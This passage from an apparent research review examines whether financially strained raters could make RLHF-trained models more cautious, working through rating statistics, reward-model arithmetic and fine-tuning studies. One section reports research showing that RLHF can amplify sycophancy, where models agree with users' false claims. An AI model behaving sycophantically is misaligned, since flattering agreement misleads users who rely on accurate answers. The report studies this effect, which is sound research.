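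Cautious clients might seek out cautious advisers, which would produce a similar pattern. Foerster and colleagues therefore looked at clients who changed advisers, and found that the adviser still mattered a great deal. For the more than half of advisers who kept investments at their own firm, the adviser's personal risk-taking was by far the strongest predictor of their clients' risk-taking, even after the researchers allowed for the characteristics of both advisers and clients.

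The best evidence that people's own attitudes enter their judgments for others comes from studies of financial advisers, though these attitudes may be beliefs more than tastes. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) found that advisers typically invested their own money just as they advised their clients to, trading often and preferring expensive funds. An earlier version of the paper (2016) concluded that differences in advisers' beliefs affected both their own investments and their advice. A rater who wrongly thinks that most start-ups fail within months could pass on that belief in equally good faith.

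Advisers have much more freedom than raters, though. They can shape a whole portfolio, while a rater chooses between two answers a model has written. The research also doesn't show that advisers who run short of money start giving more cautious advice.

### Harm to oneself and harm to others

In the image ratings from *Just a strange pic*, groups differed less when raters judged harm to others than when they judged harm to themselves. A developer could similarly ask raters how a piece of advice would affect the particular user. That might reduce differences between richer and poorer raters, but nobody appears to have tested it. It could also make the ratings stricter overall, because every group in the image study rated harm to others higher than harm to themselves, by 0.14 to 0.39 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

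### Written rules and rejected work

Raters usually have instructions, and those who need the money have a strong reason to follow them. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) asked 109 Mechanical Turk workers to label whether tweets were misogynistic hate speech, then interviewed nine other workers. Most of the nine put the instructions ahead of their own views, because a client can reject work and refuse to pay for it. One called being subjective "a big no-no". A more experienced worker felt his standing on the platform let him take his own view.

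Some raters in insecure work may keep their own attitudes to risk out of their ratings, because disagreeing with the client is riskier for them than for a rater with savings and a good record.

*Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which 94 percent of crowd workers had had work rejected or gone unpaid. Rejection also threatens future income, since many clients accept only workers with approval rates of at least 98 or 99 percent. A newcomer with 100 completed tasks falls below 99 percent at her second rejection, while someone with 10,000 can have 100 rejections and still qualify.

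Denton and colleagues point out that when instructions are unclear, workers tend to judge from the client's standpoint, often without knowing what the client wants the data for. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) asked American workers what would help them with confusing questions. The most common answer, given by 69 percent, was knowing the question's purpose.

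A rater who guesses what the client wants could favour the safe-looking answer. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the client would consider an answer harmful. If she expects the same penalty for a missed harm as for a false alarm, she should let the answer pass. If she expects the penalty for a missed harm to be three times as large, she should flag this answer and any other with more than a 25 percent chance of being considered harmful. If the client complains mainly about needless refusals, she would be more inclined to let answers pass.

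Being poorer does not change the rater's 25 percent threshold, because it makes both mistakes worse for her. It does give her a stronger reason to follow her guess about what the client wants instead of her own judgment. The effect of insecure work on caution would then depend on what raters think clients want.

The interviews offer little evidence that fear of rejection makes workers cautious. The worker who spoke of erring "on the side of caution" was the same experienced man who felt free to take his own view, and his concern was that the tweets might make people uncomfortable.

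More detailed categories do not always bring raters closer together. When the 109 workers in Hettiachchi and colleagues' study had only two labels, left-leaning workers marked 29 percent of tweets as hate speech and right-leaning workers marked 42 percent. When they could choose from five types of hate speech, the figures were 45 and 68 percent. The difference between men and women, however, was statistically significant only with two labels. Hettiachchi and colleagues also asked about weekly income and dependence on crowd work, but their main results include neither.

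#### An experiment on rules and bonuses

In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) varied both the instructions and the pay. They asked 307 people to judge from photographs whether 100 building entrances were accessible to wheelchair users. One group received detailed rules, such as that a ramp must have a handrail. Another received incomplete rules, and a third read only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Half the participants could also earn a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

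Accuracy was 85.6 percent with detailed rules, 76.8 percent with incomplete rules and 74.9 percent with the general standard. The bonus made much less difference. Accuracy was 80.1 percent among those who could earn it and 78.2 percent among the rest. The bonus also slowed people down, from about 2.5 to 3.1 seconds per image.

Detailed rules had an advantage partly because Laux and colleagues scored answers against labels that one of them had made using those same rules. A participant given only the general standard could reasonably consider a ramp without a handrail accessible and still be marked wrong. The result therefore shows that rules help people reproduce a designer's judgment, which is useful only if the developer wants that judgment.

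In Huang and colleagues' survey, 73 percent of workers said that bonuses increased their effort, although some doubted that clients would pay the bonuses. Very high pay could backfire because workers rushed to finish as many tasks as possible before others took them.

The worker surveys and the experiment suggest that instructions and pay arrangements affect ratings. Neither measured caution, so they do not show that insecure workers choose safer answers.

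Insecurity may also make raters' circumstances harder to study. About half of the workers in Huang and colleagues' survey said that questions about age would lead them to answer untruthfully, and almost a third said the same of questions about education. Some feared that a client would hold their education against them. Workers might hide their income for similar reasons, which would make any real link between income and ratings harder to detect.

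### When raters contradict themselves

A rater can pass on a stable attitude to risk only if her ratings are fairly stable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested the stability of ratings in two public datasets, PRISM and the harm scores that Li and colleagues collected from 100 Americans. In PRISM, one person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In the harm data, one rater scored two similarly dangerous requests about a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, the same rater's scores differed by more than 30 points about 17 percent of the time.

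Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters in the harm data gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of requests.

The less consistent raters were more lenient, whereas careless raters who chose the safe answer would have been stricter. If money worries made people less consistent, their ratings might therefore make a model more permissive. But the comparison does not show that inconsistency causes leniency. A strict rater who scores almost everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself, so strictness could produce some of the apparent consistency.

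There is also little evidence that inconsistent raters belong to a particular group. Demographic, political, psychological and behavioural traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, although a sample of 100 people could miss small effects. In the French and British panel, people with few resources contradicted themselves about as often as others.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that people often form an opinion only when someone asks for it. One rater scored the same neutral answer at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. The question was whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, and the answer can look balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader has in mind. Similarly, advice to stay in a steady job can look prudent or discouraging. If raters often waver like this, whatever is on their minds at the time, such as an unpaid bill, may matter more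 than their lasting attitudes to risk.

### Would a difference between strata be an error?

If poorer raters did prefer more cautious advice than richer ones, whether a developer should correct the difference would depend on what the ratings are for. In Coyne's three accounts, raters can extend the designers' own judgment, provide evidence, or have authority to decide how the model should behave. The table lists evidence about facts separately from evidence about a community's views.

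| Purpose of the ratings | Whom to recruit | What a gap between richer and poorer raters would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who can predict what the designers would say | At least one group is predicting badly |
| Provide evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | At least one group is mistaken, or each knows something the other doesn't |
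| Provide evidence about a community's views | A sample that resembles the community | The community itself is divided, and the data should show this |
| Decide how the model should behave | A random, representative group | A disagreement that needs a fair method of settling it |

The start-up question involves more than one of these purposes. How long people usually take to find another job is a factual question, and raters who have been unemployed may know more about it than the designers do. Coyne refers to standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular position can sometimes see harms that outsiders miss. This is a reason to include raters from a wide range of economic circumstances, even if their proportions do not match those in the population.

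Reasonable people can agree on the odds and still disagree about how much risk is worth taking. Coyne argues that when no independent standard can settle a question, designers may use their own judgment or let a representative group decide, but should not treat the ratings as evidence of a correct answer. He recommends dividing such tasks into separate judgments, each with suitable raters and instructions.

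Using the designers' own judgment has the advantage of keeping responsibility with the company, but it also lets designers who are well paid and comfortable with risk treat poorer raters' caution as a mistake and train it away. Giving raters authority avoids this, but Coyne sets two demanding conditions. The group must represent the public, and the designers must agree to accept its decisions. A developer that recruits raters mainly because their labor is cheap would not meet the first condition.

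Recruiting more people on low incomes would not be enough to represent their views. If they expect to lose pay for disagreeing with the client, they may give their best guess at the designers' opinion instead of their own, so a rater pool that looks representative could produce unrepresentative ratings. Coyne uses "self-defeat" for training processes whose parts work against each other in this way, as when a developer tries to learn a community's standards but removes the raters who disagree with its designers.

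## How much a shift in ratings could move a model

If money trouble changes some ratings, its effect on the model depends on how many ratings change, by how much, and how hard the developer trains on them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) sets out the calculation for raters under psychological stress, such as people who read violent material all day. The same arithmetic works for economic strain. It gives the size of the effect under given assumptions, but it isn't evidence that the effect exists, because nobody has measured the inputs.

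Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that stressed raters reward warm, validating answers, and that models trained on their ratings refuse less often when a user mentions suicide. They don't expect stress to make models more cautious.

### From ratings to answers

Suppose raters without money trouble split evenly between the cautious and the bold answer to questions like the start-up one. Strained raters supply a fraction f of the ratings and choose the cautious answer d percentage points more often. The cautious answer's overall share then rises by f × d points. If f is 40 percent and d is 5, the share rises by 2 points, from 50 to 52 percent.

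Both inputs are assumptions. The 5 points roughly match how much less often people with the lowest objective resources gambled in the French and British panel, but the gap would probably be smaller when people advise a stranger. The 40 percent is a guess, and the true share probably differs a lot between pools of platform workers and pools of well-paid specialists.

The Bradley-Terry model turns the share p of raters who prefer an answer into a reward gap:

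reward gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

An even split gives a gap of 0, and 52 percent gives ln(0.52/0.48), or about 0.08.

The effect on the chatbot's answers depends on L, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training works perfectly, a change in the reward gap multiplies the odds of the cautious answer (its probability divided by that of the bold answer) by exp(change / L). The 2-point shift multiplies these odds by about 2.2 at L = 0.1 and by about 1.17 at L = 0.5.

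The table shows how often a model would give the cautious answer with the shift if it would do so half the time without it. All the inputs are assumed, and the last row uses a pair of values from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk.

| Ratings affected | Shift in those ratings | Overall shift | Cautious answers, L = 0.1 | Cautious answers, L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 points | 2 points | 69% | 54% |
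| 20% | 5 points | 1 point | 60% | 52% |
| 40% | 1 point | 0.4 points | 54% | 51% |
| 20% | 15 points | 3 points | 77% | 56% |

AI feedback would lower f. If AI judges without the slant supplied half of the comparisons, the first row would turn into the second.

### Why the penalty matters so much

Developers use very different values of L. DPO has a setting that plays the same role, and *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) gives 0.1 as its standard value but reports its best DPO result at 5, the highest value tested. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports its best result at 0.002, the lowest value tested. At L = 5, the 2-point shift would raise the odds by less than 2 percent. At L = 0.002, perfect training would make the model give the cautious answer practically every time, although a real training run would probably stop long before that.

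*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the trained model reproduces the raters' split exactly only if L is 1 and the starting model has no preference between the answers. When L is below 1, training exaggerates the majority's preference. With no penalty, a split of 51 to 49 produces a model that always chooses the majority's answer.

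A small shift therefore matters most when raters are almost evenly split. If 90 percent of them already prefer the cautious answer, training at L = 0.1 makes the model give it almost every time, so a rise to 92 percent would make no difference a user would notice. The effect also depends on how often the starting model gives cautious answers. At L = 0.5, the 2-point shift moves a model from 50 to 54 percent cautious answers, but one that would otherwise give them 5 percent of the time moves only to 5.8 percent.

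Some developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers, which enlarges a shift in ratings before training begins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that this practice is common. If five independent raters judge each pair and each has a 52 percent chance of choosing the cautious answer, the majority chooses it 53.7 percent of the time. At L = 0.1, the odds then rise by a factor of 4.5 instead of 2.2.

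A model gives cautious advice in many different wordings, so the effect of training depends on whether cautious answers score higher as a group. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistakes. When the penalty is strong, sycophancy increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Cautious answers could therefore win most comparisons and still become less common. If they get 52 percent of the votes in nine pairs out of ten but only 20 percent in the tenth, their average reward gap is about −0.07, and training would make the model slightly bolder.

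Shapira and colleagues also tested the prediction. Public reward models gave higher scores to answers that agreed with the user on roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions in which the user had suggested something false. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answer became more sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic on the others. This supports the claim that a slant in the rewards carries over to a model's answers. It doesn't show how much of a given slant in the ratings carries over to the reward model. Experiments that train on particular groups' ratings can test that more directly.

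### When strained raters pull in opposite directions

The calculation so far assumes that strain pushes everyone the same way, but the surveys described earlier suggest it may make some people bolder. If half of the strained raters lean 5 points towards the cautious answer and half lean 5 points towards the bold one, the overall shift is zero and the model does not move. If three quarters lean towards caution and the rest towards boldness, the overall shift is 1 point instead of 2.

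The shifts cancel only if both groups rate the same kinds of question. Suppose one outsourcing firm employs mostly bold raters and handles questions about investments, while another employs mostly cautious raters and handles questions about jobs. The model could then become bolder about investments and more timid about jobs, even though the dataset's average had not changed.

Anonymous ratings can't show why raters are evenly split. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that an even split is equally consistent with undecided raters, two firm camps, and people who would have answered "neither" if allowed. Asking the same rater twice separates the first two cases, since undecided people often contradict themselves and firm ones don't, and adding a "neither" option identifies the third.

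Asking raters the same question twice is a good way to detect firm camps but a poor way to detect slight leanings. In the example where the shifts cancel, two different raters would disagree 50 percent of the time, and one rater asked twice would contradict herself 49.8 percent of the time. A developer would need roughly half a million repeated ratings to detect that difference reliably.

### When strained raters are careless

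Strain might also make raters careless, although the evidence that money worries reduce concentration is weak. Suppose attentive raters prefer the cautious answer 80 percent of the time, and 30 percent of all ratings are random. The cautious answer would then be chosen in 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50, or 71 percent, of ratings. The reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90, but the cautious answer still has the higher reward. At L = 0.5, a model that started out evenly split would give the cautious answer 86 percent of the time instead of 94 percent.

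Random carelessness among raters therefore weakens the preferences a model learns from attentive raters. The model becomes bolder where attentive raters favour caution and more cautious where they favour boldness, even though no rater's attitude to risk has changed. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved more generally in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that, with enough data, errors of the same kind for every answer don't change how the answers are ranked.

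Careless raters can reverse the majority preference only if their choices lean towards one answer. Suppose attentive raters choose the cautious answer 40 percent of the time, and 30 percent of ratings come from people who always pick the longer answer. If warnings make the cautious answer longer, it gets 0.7 × 40 + 30, or 58 percent, of the choices.

### Raters who share conditions

Raters at the same outsourcing firm may have the same payday and the same manager, and go through the same delay when wages are late. Their ratings may then resemble one another, and each additional rater provides less new information. For groups of equal size, the design effect measures the loss:

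design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

The design effect is 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of raters in each group and ρ is the correlation between raters in the same group. With 200 raters per group and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. If each rater gives one rating on a closely divided question, the margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to about 14. The expected shift is still 2 points, but it would be impossible to detect in the data.

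The correlation of 0.1 is another assumption, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that nobody has measured it for raters of AI answers. If the correlation were 0.01, the 1,000 raters would count as about 334 independent raters.

Hiring more people at the same firms helps very little. The 1,000 raters in the example work in five groups of 200. If the developer expands each group to 2,000, the 10,000 raters count as about 50 independent raters. If it instead hires 10,000 people in fifty groups of 200, they count as about 478.

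#### Why more ratings don't remove a shared shift

Collecting more ratings reduces random error but not a shift that affects the whole pool, even when the raters are completely independent. On a closely divided question, the typical random error is about half a percentage point with 10,000 independent ratings and a twentieth of a point with a million. A 2-point shift stays at 2 points in both cases.

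As a survey grows, its random error shrinks and bias makes up more of the total error. Surveys of vaccination in the United States had this problem. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) examined one survey with about 250,000 responses a week and another with about 75,000. In a blog exchange about the paper, *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), one of its researchers explains that such surveys may be no more accurate than a random sample of ten people.

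The usual check on a reward model would also miss a shared shift. Developers set aside some ratings and test how well the reward model predicts them. If those ratings come from the same pool of raters as the training ratings, they contain the same shift, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note. A reward model that had learned the shift would pass, and one that had avoided it would look slightly less accurate.

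### When the data omits raters' circumstances

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the data used to train the reward model. A rater's bank balance is hidden context. The reward model's input includes only the question and the answers, so it cannot learn that some raters preferred cautious answers because their savings had run out. It learns an average level of caution and may apply it to every user, including those with plenty of savings.

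In their main example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, who are mostly well off. These customers prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80 percent of customers are well off and lose 1 point of benefit each from reading about the grant, while the others gain 20 points each. Mentioning the grant benefits customers by 3.2 points on average, yet 80 percent of the ratings count against it. The ratings show which answer each person prefers, but not how much it matters to her.

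#### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with enough data, a reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a score used in voting. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

Suppose the start-up question has three possible answers: stay in the job, quit, or ask for a part-time trial. Forty percent of raters are short of money and rank staying first, the trial second and quitting last. Another 40 percent are financially comfortable and rank the answers in the opposite order. The other 20 percent rank the trial first and are evenly split on whether staying or quitting comes second.

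| Answer | Share against staying | Share against quitting | Share against the trial | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | – | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| Quit | 50% | – | 40% | 45% |
| Part-time trial | 60% | 60% | – | 60% |

The trial wins, although only a fifth of raters put it first. Halpern and colleagues describe this as typical of Borda count, which favours answers that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. Critics say it rewards blandness. A rater pool divided by economic circumstances could therefore produce a model that gives middling advice, and a user might mistake that for caution even if the raters were no more cautious on average.

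Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) report in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that DPO ranks answers in the same way, and that the ranking depends on which alternatives are in the data. In one of their examples, raising the share of a third answer from 2 to 4 percent reversed the order of the other two. They found similar problems in a survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car. The option that Borda count ranked first was only the second or third choice of each political group. The influence of financially strained raters could therefore depend partly on which answers the developer's model wrote for them to compare.

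#### What extra information can do

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always work out from comparisons, even unlimited ones, which answer would benefit people most on average. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more answers rather than comparisons between two. A little information about raters helps, though. Shirali and colleagues could partly correct DPO when each rating came with a second one from the same person, even without knowing anything else about that person.

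A developer can also look for signs that ratings depend on something the data doesn't record. Siththaranjan and colleagues built a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one, with a wide range where raters seem to disagree for unrecorded reasons. They tested it on Anthropic's early data, in which some ratings were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. The answers themselves accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 percent for the harmlessness data, but 53 percent when the two were combined without labels.

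The method detected that something was dividing the ratings, but it could not have shown whether the cause was different instructions or different incomes. A gap of a few points between economic strata would also produce a much weaker signal than two sets of instructions that often conflict.

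## Fine-tuning experiments on risk and on rater groups

Researchers can test how much of a slant in the data reaches a model by fine-tuning copies of the same model on different ratings or choices and comparing the results. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. These experiments cannot show whether money trouble changes the ratings themselves, and none of those described here compared models trained on ratings from richer and poorer people.

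### Training on choices between gambles

Choice data can set a model's attitude to risk, at least for gambles with money. For *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, researchers generated thousands of questions that each offered two gambles, such as a 60 percent chance of $500 and a 40 percent chance of $200, or a 30 percent chance of $1,000 and a 70 percent chance of $50. They used a utility function with a little randomness, not people, to pick the answers. They then trained six open models on these choices, and repeated the training for six different functions.

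The functions covered a wide range of risk attitudes. For example, an even chance of 800 or 200 euros has an average payoff of 500 euros. A moderately risk-averse function, the logarithm of the payoff, gives this gamble a certainty equivalent of 400 euros, while a slightly risk-averse function gives about 429 and a strongly risk-seeking one about 713.

After training with DPO, the models agreed with their function on 84.6 to 98.3 percent of new questions. Because the choices were partly random, even the function itself could predict only 94 to almost 100 percent of them. With four gambles to choose from, where guessing gives 25 percent, the models agreed with the function on 71 to 94 percent. Showing a model up to 40 of the choices in its prompt, without any training, did not work.

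These data were much cleaner than ratings from people, because every choice in a dataset came from a single function, while a rater pool mixes many attitudes. Differences in risk attitude between economic groups are also likely to be small. In the Ethiopian study described earlier, one standard deviation more land raised the certainty equivalent of a gamble by 5.5 percent of its average payoff. That is close to the gap between 400 and 429 euros and far smaller than the gap between 400 and 713.

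When two gambles have the same average payoff, the moderately and the slightly risk-averse function will usually both rank the less variable one higher. A model trained on one function's choices would therefore also match most of the other's, so high agreement does not show that training can pass on such a small difference.

The researchers also gave some of the trained models a questionnaire about risky acts in finance, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. The model trained on risk-seeking choices scored highest for financial risk-taking and judged risky acts to be less risky than the other models did. Outside finance, the models' willingness to take risks differed relatively little. Raters' willingness to risk money might therefore have little influence on a model's medical advice or refusals, unless the ratings also covered those subjects.

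### When harmlessness training changes investments

A model can also become cautious about money through training that doesn't involve gambles. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) trained separate copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to be harmless, helpful or honest, and another copy to be all three. They then asked each copy whether it was risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. In the July 2024 version of the paper, the original model mostly answered that it was risk-neutral, while the copy trained to be all three answered that it was risk-averse 98 percent of the time.

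A model's descriptions of itself are weak evidence, because Kocielnik and colleagues found that they can change without its gambling changing. Here the investments changed too. The copy with all three kinds of training staked less on an even chance of doubling or losing its money. That is a poor test of excessive caution, since the bet gains nothing on average and any risk-averse investor would refuse it. The same copy also put less money into American shares and more into government bonds, which is stronger evidence.

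Ouyang and colleagues also had the models read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and score how much each company was likely to invest. The average score fell from 0.124 for the original model to 0.050 for the harmless copy and 0.001 for the copy with all three kinds of training. The last copy's scores no longer predicted companies' later investment. It may have lost the ability to tell companies apart, which is a different problem from pessimism.

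The copies differed in the content of their training, so the experiment does not test the influence of raters. It does suggest that training content could explain a model's caution. For example, well-paid raters who teach a model to avoid harm could make it more cautious about investments than poorly paid raters who compare recipes. Raters' income may also affect risk attitudes indirectly. If poorer raters marked more answers as harmful, the extra training against harm might make the model more cautious about investments, even if the data included no questions about money.

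Such a large effect may be specific to this model and this training. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* includes scores on a 13-question test of risk tolerance, where lower scores mean more caution and people with average tolerance score 23 to 28. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 27.8 in its raw form and 25.6 after training to follow instructions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B scored 26.9 before this training and 22.7 after it. Both instruction-trained versions were more cautious but remained close to the human average.

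Instructions in the prompt changed the scores much more. The instruction-trained Llama averaged 42.2 when told to play someone like an aggressive trader and 14.7 when told to play someone like a retiree on a fixed income. However, Ouyang and colleagues found that explicit instructions to love risk did not easily reverse their models' caution. It is therefore unclear how far a developer could correct a slant from training with instructions alone.

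### Training on different groups' ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) comes closest to testing whether it matters who the raters are. Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person rated five AI answers to gender-related questions, on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Many of the answers were offensive, because they came from a model without safety training.

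The researchers then trained separate copies of seven small models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants. Both groups in each comparison contributed the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity or emotional awareness. The table gives the differences between groups in the human ratings and in the models' scores, with the models' scores converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

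| Comparison | Human ratings | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Men versus women, toxicity | 18% lower odds of a higher rating | 3.5 points higher |
| Conservatives versus liberals, emotional awareness | 27% higher odds | 4.9 points lower |
| Black versus White participants, emotional awareness | 44% higher odds | 4.6 points lower |

All three differences between models were statistically significant. The first is expected, because men saw less toxicity and the models trained on their ratings produced more of it. The other two seem reversed, because conservative and Black participants rated the answers higher for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower.

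DPO may explain this, because it trains on which of two answers has the higher rating. Adding a point to every rating doesn't change the order of the answers, so DPO learns the same thing from a generous rater as from a stricter one who ranks them the same way. Differences between the models would then come from which answers each group preferred, not from how generously it rated them. The scores also depend on how GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness, which may be closer to how liberal and White participants rate it.

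The same reasoning applies to income. If poorer raters were slightly stricter about everything, their strictness could change a model that learns from yes-or-no verdicts or from comparisons between a helpful but risky answer and a refusal, but it would not change a model that learns only which of two answers is less harmful.

#### How large are the differences?

For toxicity, 18 percent lower odds would reduce an even chance of a higher rating to 45 percent. This shift of about 5 percentage points is the same size as the one assumed for financially strained raters in the previous section. It accompanied a 3.5-point difference between models trained only on men's ratings and models trained only on women's. If the effect is proportional, replacing 40 percent of an all-female rater pool with men would change the model by about 1.4 points.

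It is only a rough assumption that differences between models are proportional to differences between raters. Ratings of emotional awareness differed more between Black and White participants than between conservatives and liberals, but the models fine-tuned on the two racial groups' ratings differed slightly less than those fine-tuned on the two political groups' ratings.

How the ratings were handled mattered at least as much as who gave them. Compared with no fine-tuning, training on every individual rating cut toxicity by 24.2 points, while training on the majority rating for each answer cut it by 15.8. The 8.4-point difference is more than twice the one between men and women. Reducing the five-point scale to two categories made the reduction in toxicity 4.4 points smaller. Ali and colleagues also compared DPO with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, on combined ratings of toxicity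 and emotional awareness. DPO reduced toxicity by 15.9 points and GRPO by only 2.0.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters carries useful information, but the amount of data may explain part of the result. Participants disagreed about roughly 85 percent of the answers, so training only on unanimous verdicts left about 260 of the 1,761 answers and reduced toxicity by 3.9 points. The number of ratings cannot be the whole explanation, because averaging the ratings of each answer reduced toxicity by 22.9 points, almost as much as keeping them all.

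#### Could chance explain the differences?

Ali and colleagues report no repeated training runs and no random-split control, which would involve dividing the raters at random, training a model on each half and measuring the difference between the two models. If random halves often produced models 4 points apart, a 4.6-point difference between models trained on Black and White raters' feedback would mean very little.

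All seven models learned from the same people, so using seven does not solve this problem. The study had 138 Black participants, who supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. If a few of them had unusual opinions, all seven models would have learned from those opinions, which would make the results look consistent.

Averaging over seven models does reduce the effect of randomness in training. Ali and colleagues tested every trained model on 1,000 general-knowledge questions unrelated to the ratings. Depending on the model, copies trained on White participants' ratings scored from 2.9 points lower to 2.6 points higher than copies trained on Black participants' ratings. The average difference across the seven models was 0.2 points. A difference of a few points in one model can easily be noise, so a similar experiment on income would need several models as well as many raters.

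The researchers recorded age, gender, ethnicity, politics and country, but not income. Some of the difference between ethnic groups could therefore reflect income, or the mix of Americans and Germans in each group. The experiment makes it plausible that changing the raters can shift a model by a few points, but it does not show why.

#### Do differences spread to other behaviour?

Models trained on women's toxicity ratings were less toxic than models trained on men's, but not measurably more or less emotionally aware. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that a rater group affects only the quality it rates. Their own results suggest some caution, because training on everyone's toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 6.8 points, almost as much as the 8.3 points from training on ratings of emotional awareness.

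Toxicity fell by 24.3 points in the same training, so each point of toxicity removed went with a change of about 0.28 points in emotional awareness. At that rate, the 3.5-point difference in toxicity between men and women would correspond to about 1 point of emotional awareness, which the experiment could easily have missed. Similarly, a group of raters who made a model slightly quicker to refuse might also make its career advice more cautious, but by too little to detect.

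### Values that come from pretraining

Before a developer collects any ratings, a model has learned from an enormous amount of text in a stage called pretraining. Its attitude to risk could come mostly from that text. Pretraining text could also influence reward models, because developers usually build them from pretrained language models.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma to words about relationships. In earlier work, a Gemma-based model had scored variations of "Love" highest and a Llama-based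 one had scored variations of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical data. The difference between Llama and Gemma shrank early in training but did not disappear. With the larger of two datasets, removing most of the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that many comparisons. One pair of models from another team, trained with a method that preserves more of the original model, still differed clearly after more than 630,000.

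Christian and colleagues measured values such as achievement and friendship, not risk. But if the same is true of attitudes to risk, a developer with a modest dataset would get a model whose caution comes more from its pretraining than from its raters. Large companies may have enough data to overcome this. Meta used 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, far more than 100,000, though perhaps only a small part of them involved risk.

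However, pretraining cannot explain differences between two copies of one model trained on different people's ratings, because both copies had the same pretraining. Ali and colleagues compared such copies and found differences with a few thousand ratings or fewer. A small dataset can apparently shift a model in one direction without erasing what it learned before.

Buchanan and Foster found that risk aversion differed between companies' models, but the companies used different pretraining data, written rules and raters. Such a comparison cannot isolate the raters' contribution, even with a full record of what each company paid its raters.

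### Do reward models agree with people on low incomes?

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared reward models with people at different income levels, though on opinions rather than risk attitudes. It used 493 questions from American opinion surveys on subjects such as science, politics and personal relationships. Elle had seven open reward models score each possible answer, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the percentage of people in each of 60 demographic groups who had chosen that answer.

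On average, people with incomes below $30,000 ranked second of the 60 groups in how closely the models matched them. The match became worse with each step up in income, and people with incomes of $100,000 or more ranked about 40th. The order of the income groups was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical orders.

The seven models came from several developers but gave similar results, which suggests a shared cause, such as similar pretraining. Another possible explanation is that the models learned the opinions of poorly paid raters. Elle did not have the raters' incomes, so she could not test either explanation.

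The method of comparison may also contribute. On Elle's measure, where 1 is a perfect match, a reward model that gives each of four ordered answers 25 percent would score 0.95 against a group that splits 30, 25, 25 and 20 percent, but only 0.73 against one that splits 60, 20, 10 and 10. If people on low incomes disagree more among themselves, a model that spreads its probability evenly would appear closer to their views.

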